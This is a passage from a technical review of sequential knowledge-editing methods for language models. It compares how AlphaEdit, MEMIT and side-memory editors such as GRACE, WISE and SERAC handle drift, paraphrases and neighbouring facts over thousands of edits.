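Results from Wang and colleagues show that this difference can matter. They recomputed targets during the sequence and compared the result with writing all 2,000 facts at once. In Qwen2.5, the two procedures gave scores within two points of each other on every measure, for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. But in Llama-3, AlphaEdit's paraphrase score was 93.9% in sequence and 77.1% in one step, while its neighbourhood score was 68.6% in sequence and 87.4% in one step. Wang and colleagues describe the results as nearly identical across all models, but these AlphaEdit scores are not. Changing one edited layer also alters the keys in later layers, so recomputed targets may not explain the whole gap.

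Targets from the edited model can work better than targets from the original model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compared the two in Qwen3-8B, using MEMIT's usual way of spreading an edit over several layers. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 93.8% with targets from the current weights and 89.7% with targets from the original weights. On zsRE, the figures were 98.3% and 88.8%. Current targets probably helped because they accounted for changes in the other edited layers. The same comparison in LLaMA3-8B, where AlphaEdit collapses, would better test whether the source of the targets causes the collapse.

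Norm-Anchor Scaling offers indirect evidence that whether the targets keep growing may matter more than which weights supply them. It takes each target's direction from the edited model but fixes its length, which was enough for AlphaEdit to last through about 21,000 single edits. Fixed-length targets stay within a bounded distance of the original values, so the limits for a joint solution apply again.

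### Is small drift a cause of stability?

The joint version of MEMIT doesn't penalize distance between weights. Yet *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* measured total drift and the disturbance of preserved outputs in three models and found that both were smallest with this editor. Accounting correctly for earlier edits and ordinary text can therefore keep drift small, even when the editor doesn't aim for that.

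For fixed targets, the sum of AlphaEdit's updates solves a joint problem that penalizes total drift, although its formula appears to limit only the size of each step. This extra penalty gave AlphaEdit no visible advantage over MEMIT in the Llama-3 experiment, where both methods included earlier keys. Similarly, removing RLSEdit's penalty on total drift lowered efficacy by only about three points in one model and not at all in another.

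These findings suggest that small drift mostly results from solving the right problem. The evidence that drift never matters is weaker, because none of these experiments varied only the distance from the original weights while holding constant the joint solution's effect on the edited facts and preserved keys. The size of the target values also still matters, because the stability results depend on those values not growing without limit.

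### Leaving the original weights unchanged

Some editors store new facts outside the original weights, so total drift is zero however many edits they make. GRACE keeps a list of keys and values, and replaces a layer's output when an input matches a stored key. WISE trains an added module and activates it based on the similarity of inputs. MEMOIR also adds memory weights, but assigns different edits to different subsets of them. SERAC keeps edits in an external memory and trains a classifier to select the inputs that use it. IKE adds examples of edited facts to the prompt.

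*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compared these editors with the joint version of AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score | Memory | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0% | 13.8% | 21.6% | 36 GB | 0.55 s |
| WISE | 97.2% | 22.5% | 15.8% | 37 GB | 0.38 s |
| MEMOIR | 78.1% | 40.2% | 21.5% | 39 GB | 0.47 s |
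| SERAC | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 37 GB | 0.62 s |
| IKE | 100.0% | 51.2% | 21.1% | 46 GB | 1.28 s |
| AlphaEdit, joint version | 92.5% | 71.4% | 20.8% | 36 GB | 0.32 s |

Most of the side memories preserved neighbouring facts slightly better than the weight editor, but all of them did much worse on paraphrases. A stored fact helps only if the system retrieves it when it is relevant. GRACE's strict matching protects unrelated inputs but misses most rewordings, much like a weight update that is too small to affect a paraphrase.

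Leaving the original weights unchanged doesn't rule out interference either. WISE's added module affected neighbouring facts, and MEMOIR failed on more than a fifth of its own edit prompts. Edits that share weights in a side memory may overwrite each other there.

GRACE's results depend heavily on the set-up. Lyu and colleagues also tested it on 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and found an efficacy of only 7.8%, a paraphrase score of 10.2% and a neighbourhood score of 89.2%. An unedited model gets almost exactly these scores by the same comparison of probabilities, so the stored edits apparently had almost no effect in that test. In the other test, they succeeded on every edit prompt.

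CounterFact's invented facts may be a poor guide to maintaining a model over time. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit from real Wikidata edits. Its first version has more than 500,000 question–answer pairs, and an automatic process can extend it as Wikidata changes. They used it to compare knowledge editing with continual fine-tuning and with retrieval augmentation, which looks up relevant facts and adds them to the prompt. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* cites their work as evidence that editors typically degrade after a few hundred edits if they don't account for earlier edits. Some newer weight editors, such as StableEdit, remain effective for far more edits on this benchmark.

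Weight editing and external storage also use memory and computation differently. For each edited layer of LLaMA3-8B, the joint method stores about 0.8 GB for the inverse of A and 0.2 GB for the original matrix, however many edits it makes. The edited model needs no extra computation to answer a question. A side memory or retrieval system has to search or route every input, and any text it adds to the prompt makes the prompt longer. But an operator can correct a retrieved fact by replacing one record. A model can also reason well with the right facts in its prompt, as unedited Qwen3 did on MQuAKE, though a retrieval system would first have to find those facts.
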